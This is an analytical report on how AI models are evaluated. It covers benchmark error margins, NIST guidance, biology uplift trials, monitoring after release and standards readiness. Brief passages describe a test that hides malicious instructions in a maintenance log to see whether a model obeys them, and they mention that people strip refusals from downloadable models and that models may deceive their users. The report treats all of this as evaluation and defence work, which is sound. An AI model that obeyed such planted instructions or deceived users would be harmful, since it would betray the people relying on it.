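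An invented example shows the difference. A benchmark has 200 break-in tasks, and a model attempts each one five times. It always solves 120 of them, never solves 40, and solves the other 40 half the time. Its score is (120 + 20) / 200, or 70 per cent.

First, suppose the evaluator repeats the whole test on the same 200 tasks. The score can change only because of the 40 uncertain ones. A single run on one of these has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the average of five runs has a variance of 0.05. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is

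√(40 × 0.05) / 200 = 0.0071

The usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 1.4 percentage points.

Now suppose a different team had written the 200 tasks. They might have included more easy ones, or more that the model can't do at all, and the score would change for that reason too. The averages for individual tasks, which are 1, 0 or somewhere around a half, have a variance of about 0.17. Nearly all of it (0.16) comes from differences between tasks, and the remaining 0.01 from luck on the uncertain ones. The standard error is now

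√(0.17 / 200) = 0.029

which gives a margin of about 5.7 points, four times as wide.

Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that solves more than 67 per cent of tasks. On these 200 tasks, the model's range is 68.6 to 71.4 per cent, so it exceeds the threshold. For tasks of this kind in general, the range is 64.3 to 75.7 per cent, which includes the threshold, so the evidence is inconclusive. If the model's true rate on such tasks were 67 per cent, it would score 70 per cent or more on about 15 out of 100 new sets of 200 tasks.

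A fixed benchmark removes this doubt if the law is only about the official 200 tasks, because the narrow margin is then the right one. But a criminal has no reason to keep to those tasks. A rule about general ability would have to specify how to treat a model whose range includes 67 per cent. The safeguards would cover this model if they apply whenever any part of the range is above that threshold, but not if they apply only when the whole range is.

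This table shows how both margins change with the size of the test, assuming the same mix of tasks.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Margin for these tasks (points) | Margin for tasks of this kind (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 800 | 5 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 5 | 2.8 | 11.4 |

Running each task more times soon stops narrowing the wider margin, and only adding tasks will narrow it much. With five runs per task, the evaluator would need about 730 tasks before a score of 70 per cent was clearly above 67.

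The row with 50 tasks shows the drawback of the Network's advice on tuning. An evaluator who sets aside three quarters of a 200-task benchmark for tuning has only 50 tasks left for the final result, which doubles the wider margin to 11.4 points. But using the same tasks for both tuning and the final result is also risky. If the evaluator tried 20 equally good prompts once each on all 200 tasks, the best would score about 3 points above the model's true rate by luck. Having many more tasks would solve both problems, but tasks are expensive to write.

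Evaluators also have to choose how to combine the five runs. The 70 per cent figure is the average over all of them. Counting a task as solved if any run succeeds gives about 79 per cent, while requiring all five to succeed gives about 61 per cent, which is under the threshold. The Network tells evaluators to choose the method that fits their purpose and to document it. For misuse, 79 per cent is probably the most relevant figure, at least where an attacker can try again and tell when an attack has worked.

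### The statistical model in AI 800-3

NIST recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model and state its assumptions. The one it demonstrates starts from the same idea as CAISI's ranking of DeepSeek V4 Pro, written here with the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit P(correct) = ability − difficulty

The important addition is to treat the items as a sample. The analyst assumes that each item's difficulty is a random draw from a bell curve, and uses the results to estimate the curve's width. This makes difficulty a random effect, and the statistical model a generalized linear mixed model. The generalized accuracy is the AI model's average chance of success over the entire curve, including difficulties that no item in the benchmark has.

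Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading models and three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, says that the method gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averaging, but with narrower margins. It also shows that the common formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of items, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy. In the invented case, the formula would give 5.7 points instead of the correct 1.4. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the exact items in a benchmark but not on items of that kind in general, so a ranking that is sound for benchmark accuracy can be doubtful for generalized accuracy.

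The method also showed that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, the difficulty labels assigned by the question writers were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, a committee that set its pass mark on the questions labeled "expert" might not be using the hardest ones for a model.

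The models averaged roughly 83 per cent on each of two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, but their results varied in different ways. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On questions about whether arguments are logically valid, the difficulty was more even, but the models' answers to the same question varied more from one attempt to the next.

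The narrower margins depend on assumptions. For example, a single bell curve might fit badly if a benchmark mixed school exercises with research problems. NIST says the method offers some ways to check the assumptions, and that checking them can expose problems in the benchmark's design.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody has a list of all possible break-in tasks to sample from. People who write benchmarks choose tasks they can think of and that a computer can grade. If they leave out a whole type of attack, even the 5.7-point margin will be too narrow, and no formula applied to the existing items will correct it.

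Neither margin covers differences in how evaluators set up the test. Those differences may be why GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score differed between two official reports. NIST acknowledges in AI 800-2 that a statistical analysis may not account for prompt format or task conditions.

### Reporting the result

AI 800-2 recommends that evaluators share details of the test and the data, consider reporting results for individual items as well as averages, and qualify their claims. NIST lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, meaning one that isn't yet established. Under the Network's guide, evaluators should at least report the uncertainty in their scores.

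Many published benchmarks fall well short of this. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored 12 well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. The four papers on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66, and the eight on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models or fully specified the software environment, which another team would need to repeat the test exactly. Ghaderi did the scoring alone in a single pass, so the averages are rough, but readers can easily check that the costs are missing.

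Full disclosure also has drawbacks, because developers may train on published items and a detailed report on a biological or cyber test could help someone cause harm. Canada's AI safety institute, writing for the Network, argues for being as transparent as possible about a test's purpose and method while withholding hazardous data and details of successful jailbreaks. Outsiders then have to trust the institute about the items, as they would with a blind test written into a standard.

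### What the public comments criticized

NIST said in January that it didn't plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, so the only ones available are those that commenters released themselves, which may not be typical.

The most detailed criticism is in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University. They praise the structure of the draft but object that benchmark evaluations measure almost nothing except accuracy. In their view, evaluators should also measure reliability, which they divide into four parts:

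- consistency, whether a model does the same thing when it repeats a task
- robustness, whether it copes with reworded instructions and technical faults
- predictability, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, how much harm its failures cause

NIST treats the number of runs per task as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton group wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement and uses five per task in its own work.

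For example, two models could both score 70 per cent on 200 tasks. The first always solves the same 140 tasks and fails the other 60, while the second has a 70 per cent chance of solving each task. A company could use the first model safely by keeping it away from the 60 tasks it fails, but it could not predict which tasks the second would fail.

For misuse, however, the less reliable model can be the more dangerous one, if the attacker loses little from failed attempts. An attacker who tries each task five times with the first model still succeeds on only 70 per cent of the tasks. With the second, at least one of the five attempts will work more than 99 per cent of the time. The Princeton researchers are mostly concerned with companies that deploy agents, and a reliability score designed for those companies could mislead an official who is worried about crime. Repeated runs are useful to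 both the companies and the official, because an average score alone doesn't distinguish the two models.

The group tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped well with real technical failures, such as a service that didn't respond, but performed worse after a harmless change of wording. The researchers used a limited set of benchmarks and call their findings preliminary. The newest models they tested are now about a year old, so the size of the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed.

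They also found that mistakes in a benchmark affect reliability scores more than accuracy scores. Some of the official answers in τ-bench, a customer service simulation, were wrong, so a model that confidently gave the right answer on those tasks looked overconfident. When the group removed the known errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent. A committee that wanted to set a fixed reliability test would therefore need items with unusually few errors.

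Despite these problems, the Princeton researchers suggest that reliability thresholds could inform decisions about deploying AI. They point out that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets before they enter service, and that these targets vary with the consequences of failure. For example, a model with 90 per cent accuracy might be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the Box Commons, a little-known group, notes that certifiers, regulators and insurers increasingly rely on evaluation results. It wants NIST to address evaluation for certification and to recognize that many people who use the results have no technical training. This is a fair point, because the guidance doesn't set a pass mark. If no official body sets an acceptable score, an insurer deciding whether to offer cover will choose one itself.

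A coalition of civil rights and civil society organizations also replied, commending NIST for trying to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and asking it to strengthen and expand the work (*Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, 2026).

### How Singapore and Japan approach the same problem

Singapore's main guide, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, covers products that companies build on top of a model. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation issued version 1.0 in 2026. The International Network refers evaluators to the kit for practical matters such as trying a small test first, choosing between automatic graders and deciding which errors matter most. For example, a company that uses a model to sort job applications should choose its measure based on whether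 it cares more about missing a good candidate or letting a weak one through.

Singapore's AI safety institute, which has also written for the Network, advises evaluators testing whole systems to identify the relevant risks, build a realistic test environment, and examine both the result and how the system reached it. This is easier for an application than for a foundation model, because the company knows who will use the product and what for. It can estimate how serious each kind of mistake would be and use that to set its own pass mark.

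Japan's AI Safety Institute published its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* in September 2024, well before AI 800-2. The guide lists ten qualities to examine, including control of toxic output, fairness, privacy, security and robustness, and gives examples of what to check under each, so it is more of a checklist of subjects than a procedure. An evaluator who used both documents would know what to test and how, but would still have to choose the benchmarks and decide what score was good enough.

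## What does official guidance offer beyond benchmarks?

A benchmark score describes how a model performs under test conditions. The harm a model does also depends on who uses it, which safeguards they have to get past, and what they use it on. Take criminals who want to break into company networks. The number of extra break-ins a model causes is roughly

extra break-ins = N × a × (p₁ − p₀)

where N is the number of people who try, a is the share who get the model past its safeguards, p₁ is their chance of success with its help, and p₀ is their chance without it.

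In an invented example, 1,000 amateurs each attempt a break-in, and the model raises their chance of success from 2 to 5 per cent. If anyone can download the model and strip out its refusals, a is 1 and there are 30 extra break-ins. If the developer keeps the model behind filters that stop nine people in ten, there are 3 extra break-ins. If the 1,000 people are professionals, a downloadable model might raise their chance only from 40 to 41 per cent, which makes 10 extra break-ins. The model has the same score on a hacking benchmark in all three cases.

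NIST has published or drafted guidance and research on several methods that cover what the benchmark leaves out.

### Uplift studies

An uplift study estimates p₁ − p₀ directly. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups, give one group an AI system, leave the other with ordinary resources such as web search, and compare the share of each group that completes a task.

The official guidance on these studies is still NIST's November draft, SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. NIST is unlikely to finish it before spring. Researchers have already run large trials and disagree about what the results mean.

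The organization Active Site ran one of those trials in 2025. It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt hands-on tasks modeled on a viral rescue, which means recovering infectious virus from genetic material. Of the participants, 77 had access to language models and 76 had only the internet. The researchers defined success in advance as completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus.

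*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) succeeded, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models may therefore have cut the novices' success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

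The trial is weak evidence that the models were safe, because very few people succeeded in either group and studying rare outcomes requires large samples. By a standard calculation, a trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, would need about 250 to 280 people in each group. Each group would be more than three times the size of Active Site's, and each participant would need up to eight weeks in a laboratory.

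The result also depends on which participants the researchers count. Among all participants, more people with language models succeeded at growing cells, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among those who stayed for the full eight weeks, 51 of 64 succeeded with language models and 40 of 64 without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). The second result deserves some caution because people who drop out may differ between the two groups, and because this was one of several tasks. Still, officials could conclude that the trial did or did not find a significant effect, depending on which group they used, which is a good reason for a standard to specify which participants to count.

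Some people take the overall result as proof that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, or know-how that comes only from practice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and their colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND checked this against the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. They looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17, choose a method of joining them, and join them by hand.

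The original paper counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them ended up with the right product, so the difficulty seemed to be in the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another 4 used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did. That is 41 per cent, about twice the 21 per cent implied by the original count.

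Choosing the pieces is desk work, so a good language model should be able to help, but the models of mid-2025 often gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials could find more uplift. If they are right, the trial's main result was out of date for the newest models within about a year.

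Another group's study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found a very different result when novices did tasks on a computer. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent and multiplied their odds of a right answer by 4.16 (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On one set of virology questions, novices with the models averaged 28 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those without.

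Both results can be correct, because answering questions about a virus is a different task from producing one. The laboratory trial is closer to the harm governments worry about, but the computer study gives a much clearer number. Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that people should read AI safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. The computer study supports a claim about knowledge and problem-solving. Neither study measured what a motivated group with money and a trained biologist could do.

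A standard that required "an uplift study" without naming the task would therefore let a developer choose the kind of study more likely to give a favorable result. Fixing the task would solve this, but the committee would then face some of the same problems as with a fixed benchmark, and each result would cost far more.

### An assessment for each organization

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces AI 200-2, a draft for organizations that want to test an AI system against their own goals. NIST released it in August and took comments until 6 October. By early December there was no sign of a final version or a new number.

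The method has four stages, which take an organization from its objectives to a customized assessment called a TEVV-Athlon. The AI system goes through a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts the organization wants to measure.

A water company might want a model to help its engineers repair control software. Its objective is faster repairs with no dangerous changes to the pumps, so it needs to measure correctness, security and time saved. It could plan three events. In the first, the model repairs 50 faults that engineers have already fixed. In the second, security staff hide malicious instructions in a maintenance log and see whether the model follows them. In the third, ten engineers use the model for a month on a copy of the real system. The tools could include a program that checks each repair, a record of the changes that engineers reject,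 and a questionnaire. The company could then use evidence on all three measures to decide whether to buy the model.

The company would learn much more from this than from a public software benchmark. But if a second water company chose 50 easier faults and skipped the hidden instructions, the two companies' results would not be comparable. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents this freedom as the draft's purpose, since it lets organizations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. The name is slightly misleading here, because decathletes all compete in the same ten events and their results are converted to points using a published table.

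The framework also suits a buyer better than a government. A water company has good reason to look for faults that would damage its own pumps, but less reason to check whether the same model would help someone attack a different company. A developer that built an assessment around its own objectives could leave out misuse entirely.

NIST also asked commenters to help define the four terms in TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), so the definitions were still unsettled in autumn 2026.

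### The ARIA pilot

NIST has also tried combining several kinds of test itself, in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST (2025) reported on the first pilot in AI 700-2, a finished report. Developers submitted applications built on generative AI, and NIST tested them in three harmless scenarios that stood in for more serious risks:

- An application that discusses television series had to avoid revealing the plot. Spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information.
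- A meal planner had to respect users' diets and preferences. This stood in for the risks of personalization, such as harmful bias.
- A travel planner had to give accurate information. This stood in for confident false statements.

An application could also break its rules by being too cautious, for instance by refusing to name other series an actor had appeared in.

NIST tested at three levels. Model testing used a short list of prepared prompts, much like a small benchmark. The list for television had three prompts, all about the series *Friends*. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for example by getting it to recommend a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people used the application as they normally might, then answered questions about the experience.

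Seven annotators assessed the 508 resulting conversations. NIST combined their judgements with the testers' answers into a score called the Contextual Robustness Index, which goes up to 10. Higher scores mean more risk. The table gives the scores for validity and reliability in NIST's three published examples.

| Level of testing | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
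| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application with a different task. Within a column, the overall score is the highest of the scores from the three levels, and a different level scored highest for each application. Using only the prepared prompts would have given the travel planner a quarter of the score it got from red teaming.

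The prepared prompts could also make an application look worse than it did in ordinary use. The meal planner scored 6.30 on them but only 2.80 in field testing, probably because the eight prompts were unusually awkward. One was a request for hamburgers and hot dogs for a person with coeliac disease, and another was a request for them "the more raw, the better".

Users and annotators also disagreed about risk in field testing. Users of the travel and meal planners saw less risk than the annotators did (1.67 against 3.06 for travel), while users of the television guide saw more (5.00 against 3.58). A traveller may not notice a false statement about a bus route, so user satisfaction is a poor measure of some risks.

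Grading was difficult even for television plots. Before calibration, annotators reached the question of whether an application had broken its rules in 741 cases, and they couldn't tell in 111 of them. After calibration, they recorded 49 violations and 218 cases without one.

The index is at an early stage. NIST decided which questions counted toward validity and reliability only after testing was over, which leaves room for fitting the choice to the data. It plans to decide this during the design stage in future, and is still working on how to include uncertainty in the scores. It is also unclear how well results from the stand-ins apply to serious risks. Someone who wants a dangerous recipe will probably try harder than a volunteer who wants to know how *Friends* ends, and developers will have put more work into stopping the model from providing the recipe.

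### Monitoring after release

All these methods test systems under controlled conditions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) points out that such tests can't reproduce the variety of real use. NIST published the final version in March 2026 as AI 800-4. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in spring 2025, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

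The report divides monitoring into six categories:

- functionality, whether the system still works as intended
- operations, whether the service is consistent
- human factors, such as whether the system is transparent to its users
- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with rules
- large-scale impacts on people

Misuse of a foundation model falls mainly under security. For example, a developer could look for accounts that send many requests for attack code. Such monitoring provides some of the only direct evidence on N, the number of people who try to misuse the model, and a, the share of them who get past the safeguards.

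AI 800-4 mostly lists obstacles to monitoring AI systems. Rao and colleagues found few trusted methods or tools and no settled vocabulary. Companies share little information about their data, their models' components or incidents. Systems spread faster than organizations can hire people able to monitor them, and incentives inside companies can also hinder monitoring. Some problems are technical, such as detecting drift (a gradual change in how a system behaves), keeping logs when a service runs on many machines, and recognizing when a model is deceiving its users. There is also no agreement on who should monitor, what they should look for and how often.

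Open-weight models are harder to monitor because a developer can watch the traffic on its own service but can't see what people do with a model they download and run on their own computers. To detect misuse of models like GLM-5.2, a government would have to look for evidence among the victims, such as reports of cyberattacks. Rao and colleagues don't cover these broader indicators because they limit their study to the AI system and the components it directly interacts with.

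Workshop participants repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, from field studies to incident tracking. NIST has made some progress on incident tracking. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced IR 8621, a report on a May 2026 meeting with more than 400 participants. The future tasks it lists include collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. These overlap heavily with the gaps in AI 800-4, which suggests that NIST is still describing the problem. NIST has since issued key practices for handling incidents, but they concern model training and evaluation.

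### How the methods compare

NIST hasn't ranked these methods, so the following table is a rough judgement based on the studies and documents above.

| Method | Cost | Speed | Comparability | Closeness to real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift study | High, especially in a laboratory | Months | Good between groups in one study, poor between studies | High if the task is realistic |
| Customized assessment (AI 200-2) | Depends on the events chosen | Days to months | Poor between organizations | High for the organization's own use, low for misuse elsewhere |
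| Combined testing (ARIA) | Moderate, mostly for testers and annotators | Weeks to months | Possible if the scenarios are the same | Moderate, and lower with harmless stand-ins |
| Monitoring after release | Continuous | Results only after people use the model | Poor without shared definitions | Highest, where anyone can see the use |

A benchmark is cheaper and faster than any of these methods, and its scores are easier to compare. A government that has a few weeks before a model's release can't wait for a laboratory trial with 500 people. It could use a benchmark to decide which models need a trial, but it would have to choose what score triggers one and justify that choice with evidence from trials that researchers have already run.

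## How do standards bodies judge whether a subject is ready for a standard?

Before a committee can choose a test or a pass mark, somebody has to decide that the subject is ready for a standard. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), numbered AI 100-5, is the fullest public account of how an official body decides this. NIST wrote it under an executive order by President Biden. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST reissued the plan that April with only minor editorial changes, in an edition credited to Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025). NIST staff were still presenting the plan's ranking of subjects as current in March 2026, in *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026). NIST doesn't seem to have renumbered the plan.

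### Four criteria and three tiers

NIST judges each subject by four criteria:

- whether experts and other interested groups widely agree that an international standard is needed
- whether involving people from many countries would make the standard better, faster or more widely used
- whether having the standard soon would make it much more useful, for instance because other standards depend on it
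- whether enough scientific work exists, or could exist, to support a sound standard

It then sorts the subjects into three tiers. Subjects in the top tier urgently need standards and are ready for them. Those in the middle tier need more scientific work or maturity, and those in the bottom tier, such as techniques for explaining a model's outputs, need basic research.

Only one of the four criteria is about the science, so strong demand can help raise a subject's ranking. NIST also uses "ready" loosely, so a subject can qualify for the top tier if work on it now would bring people closer to agreeing on a future standard, even if they couldn't write that standard yet.

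Testing is spread over more than one tier.

| What a standard could fix | NIST's judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Ready | An ISO/IEC vocabulary exists, but newer terms such as "red-teaming" need agreement |
| General testing methods and metrics | Ready | Research exists on matters common to all tests, such as showing construct validity |
| Red-teaming, field tests and methods for safety risks | Listed under "ready", but needing more study | Researchers don't yet know which methods work best |
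| Test datasets | Needs more work | People must first agree on what to test and how |
| Pass marks | Not ranked | How organizations should set their tolerance for risk needs more basic work |

Testing for dangerous capabilities falls mostly in the third row. For convenience, NIST gave each broad topic a single place in the ranking, which put this testing under "ready", but it acknowledged that the less mature parts would fit better in the middle tier. NIST named risks to safety as an area for further study, but someone who read only the summary could conclude that it considered safety testing ready for a standard.

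NIST makes datasets wait more because of the order in which decisions should be made than because of the quality of the data. If a committee chose 200 break-in tasks before deciding whether it was worried about amateurs or professionals, its choice would settle that question without any discussion. Tasks that amateurs usually fail would be suitable for evaluating the risk from amateurs, while evaluating the risk from professionals would require much harder tasks.

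Useful measurement sometimes comes before good theory. Instrument makers had useful thermometers, with fixed points such as boiling water, more than a century before physicists had a good theory of temperature. People may likewise work out what they mean by "help with a cyberattack" by arguing over actual tasks. But the comparison is limited, because a developer can train a model on a published test, while publishing a thermometer's design doesn't change how water boils.

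NIST is already making its own test data without waiting for a dataset standard. In July 2026 it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This is consistent with the plan, because an agency can replace the data in its own testing programme whenever it likes, and developers who use a different test aren't breaking a standard.

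### The warning, and the evidence behind the ranking

NIST warns in the plan that trying to "get ahead of the underpinning science and engineering" may produce a standard that is unhelpful, counterproductive or even technically incoherent. It extends the warning to tools that help people apply standards, which it says include benchmarks and datasets. This is probably the clearest official statement of the case against fixing a benchmark too early.

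The plan also gives a reason to hurry. NIST would like standards to be performance-based, but that requires ways to measure results. Until those measures exist, NIST says, frameworks for managing risk through set processes are especially important. NIST therefore treats process standards partly as a substitute for performance standards it can't yet write.

NIST acknowledges that it applied the four criteria for readiness qualitatively. It gave no scores or weights, and it called for more thinking about how to assess readiness rigorously. It also noted that research on whether standards work consists mostly of individual examples.

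NIST had thin evidence for putting general testing methods in the top tier. It gave two examples of supporting research, and neither was finished. One was its own AI 200-2, the TEVV-Athlon framework, which didn't come out until two years later, and then as a draft with its basic terms still unsettled. The other was ISO/IEC 17847, a technical specification that a committee had agreed to write. For tests of bias, NIST could at least cite a finished report. The ranking may still be right, but "ready" was a forecast about work in progress, and for general methods that forecast has so far been optimistic.

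### What NIST drafted when the subject was "ready"

NIST's later work is the best test of the ranking. In March 2025, NIST started the Zero Drafts project to speed up AI standards and chose TEVV as one of two subjects. The outline it released that July, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), was more cautious than the plan. It proposed a general framework and ruled out detailed technical requirements because "the field is developing too rapidly to allow for such standardization at this point."

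The body of the standard would define terms, explain how they relate, and set out what an organization needs to test well, such as clear objectives, a budget and independent assessors. NIST would put particular methods in an appendix because they are very diverse and some are immature. It describes the appendix as a necessarily incomplete catalogue, in which each entry would give a method's inputs, strengths and limits, including any problems with contamination. NIST also asked reviewers whether it should handle methods differently.

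The outline uses "evaluation" as the general term for judging whether something meets a set of criteria. Testing is evaluation by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks whether it suits a particular use, which requires the evaluator to know the user and the context.

A developer whose model passes a software benchmark at the level it promised a customer has verified the model. To validate the model for a water company's pumps, the developer must know how the company will use it, and it can't know every use of a foundation model. If ISO and IEC adopted these definitions, claiming to have "validated" a foundation model without naming a use would make no sense under the standard. This would be a modest gain, but it would make some safety claims easier to challenge without requiring anyone to agree on a benchmark.

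NIST also wants testers to tell readers how long a result is likely to remain valid. Results go out of date when the system or the conditions around it change, so an organization may have to repeat the evaluation regularly. A standard could require an expiry date on every result without specifying which test to use.

NIST's zero draft on testing is late. The project page, last revised on 30 July 2026, still listed only an outline for testing, and no full draft appears to have followed. Schlenoff (2026), who heads NIST's AI standards division, told an ANSI meeting in *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* that NIST had released two zero drafts, including one on testing, but may have been counting the outline. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes the documentation draft, released in July, as the project's first document.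 According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the group of outside organizations helping with the testing draft expected to resume work in earnest in August 2026.

When NIST finishes the draft, it will submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, known as SC 42. NIST will then have no more influence than any other contributor. If it submitted the draft in early 2027 and ISO kept to its usual 18 to 36 months, the standard would appear between mid-2028 and early 2030. CAISI dropped six of its benchmarks within ten months, so it seems right to leave benchmarks out of a standard that takes this long to publish.

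### What international and British standards fix

ISO and IEC have no published formula for readiness either. A member proposes a project, the other members vote, and enough countries have to offer experts to do the work. The process shows whether members want a standard and will work on it, but scientific evidence affects the decision only as far as it persuades voters. In its March 2026 presentation, NIST invited Americans to help form coalitions to "push back on ill-founded work", so the objection that a subject is too new to standardise can be a negotiating position as well as a scientific judgement.

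The main ISO/IEC work on testing is the 42119 series, which SC 42 is writing with software-testing experts. Part 2, published in 2025, outlines how to apply general software-testing standards to AI systems. The March presentation lists two parts on red-teaming among the projects NIST contributes to. Testers who follow the series will learn how to plan and document their work, but will still have to choose the test items and the acceptable score.

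NIST also contributes to other ISO/IEC projects that fix metrics, which are the formulas for turning results into a score. ISO/IEC 4213 covers metrics for classification and similar tasks, and ISO/IEC 23282 covers metrics for language tasks. A metric can be ready for a standard long before a dataset is.

A developer runs a filter on 1,000 requests, 50 of which are malicious. The filter blocks 80 requests, and 40 of those are malicious. Three common metrics give these results:

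- accuracy, the share of all requests it handled correctly: (40 + 910) / 1,000 = 95 per cent
- precision, the share of blocked requests that were malicious: 40 / 80 = 50 per cent
- recall, the share of malicious requests that it blocked: 40 / 50 = 80 per cent

A filter that blocked nothing would also be 95 per cent accurate, because 950 of the 1,000 requests were harmless, but its recall would be zero. A committee could require developers to report recall without choosing the test requests. That would prevent one misleading claim, but a developer could still raise the filter's recall by testing it on malicious requests that were easy to spot.

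The British Standards Institution (BSI) represents Britain in ISO and publishes national standards, while the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) researches measurement and maintains the country's physical units. With the Alan Turing Institute, they run the AI Standards Hub, which helps people find AI standards and take part in writing them. A committee can set more specific requirements when its subject is narrower. For example, BSI's BS 30440, a 2023 standard on validating AI for healthcare, sets auditable criteria for a product from its conception to its monitoring in use, so an assessor can decide whether a supplier has met them. But the evidence still has to suit the particular product, and the standard doesn't name one benchmark for all medical AI.

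Standards for agents are further behind. Schlenoff said in summer 2026 that agents had no consensus standards yet, and that approaches designed for older predictive systems were "brittle" when applied to them. NIST started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, more than a year after such systems came into use.

### What commenters told NIST

Business groups liked the cautious outline. TechNet (2025), which represents technology executives, praised NIST for offering a framework instead of "mandating prescriptive TEVV methods". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that voluntary standards are flexible enough to keep up with rapid change. The science may still be immature, but these groups' support is only weak evidence of that, because their members would have to run any test that a standard specified, and some would risk failing it.

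Hugging Face (2025) criticized the scope, arguing that evaluation isn't limited to TEVV because people also use exploratory testing, safety evaluations, studies of real-world effects and other methods to evaluate AI. NIST already uses "evaluation" as its broadest term, so part of this dispute is about the acronym. The concern about scope matters more, because this framework, like the TEVV-Athlon, starts from an organization's own objectives.

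NIST received 57 comments on the 2024 plan. The commenters listed in NIST (2024) include OpenAI, Microsoft, privacy groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the campaign group Control AI, and the attorney general of Tennessee with 13 other states. Civil society groups have tended to ask NIST for more, as the coalition that replied to AI 800-2 did.

### "We need a science of evals"

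Apollo Research, a London organization that tests models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, argued early on that the field of evaluations should mature first. In its January 2024 essay *We need a science of evals*, it pointed out that companies had begun to base safety decisions on evaluations and that laws might follow. Failing an evaluation could then cost a developer a lot of money, and the developer might challenge the result in court. Apollo thought the evaluations of the time wouldn't stand up to that scrutiny.

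Its main evidence was how much scores depended on the prompt. Sclar and colleagues (2023) had found differences of up to 76 percentage points from small changes in formatting, and Anthropic had reported that changes such as writing "(1)" instead of "(A)" could move a score by about 5 points. The largest differences came from open models that are now several generations old. Scores now probably depend less on punctuation and more on the software around the model.

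Apollo described three stages in the life of a field. At first, researchers explore and agree on few practices. Next, the people involved settle on informal norms. A mature field has formal standards and statistical estimates of confidence, everyone knows what follows from a result, and the field is "ready for law". Apollo compared the three stages with aviation in the early twentieth century, from about 1920 to 1950, and after about 1960.

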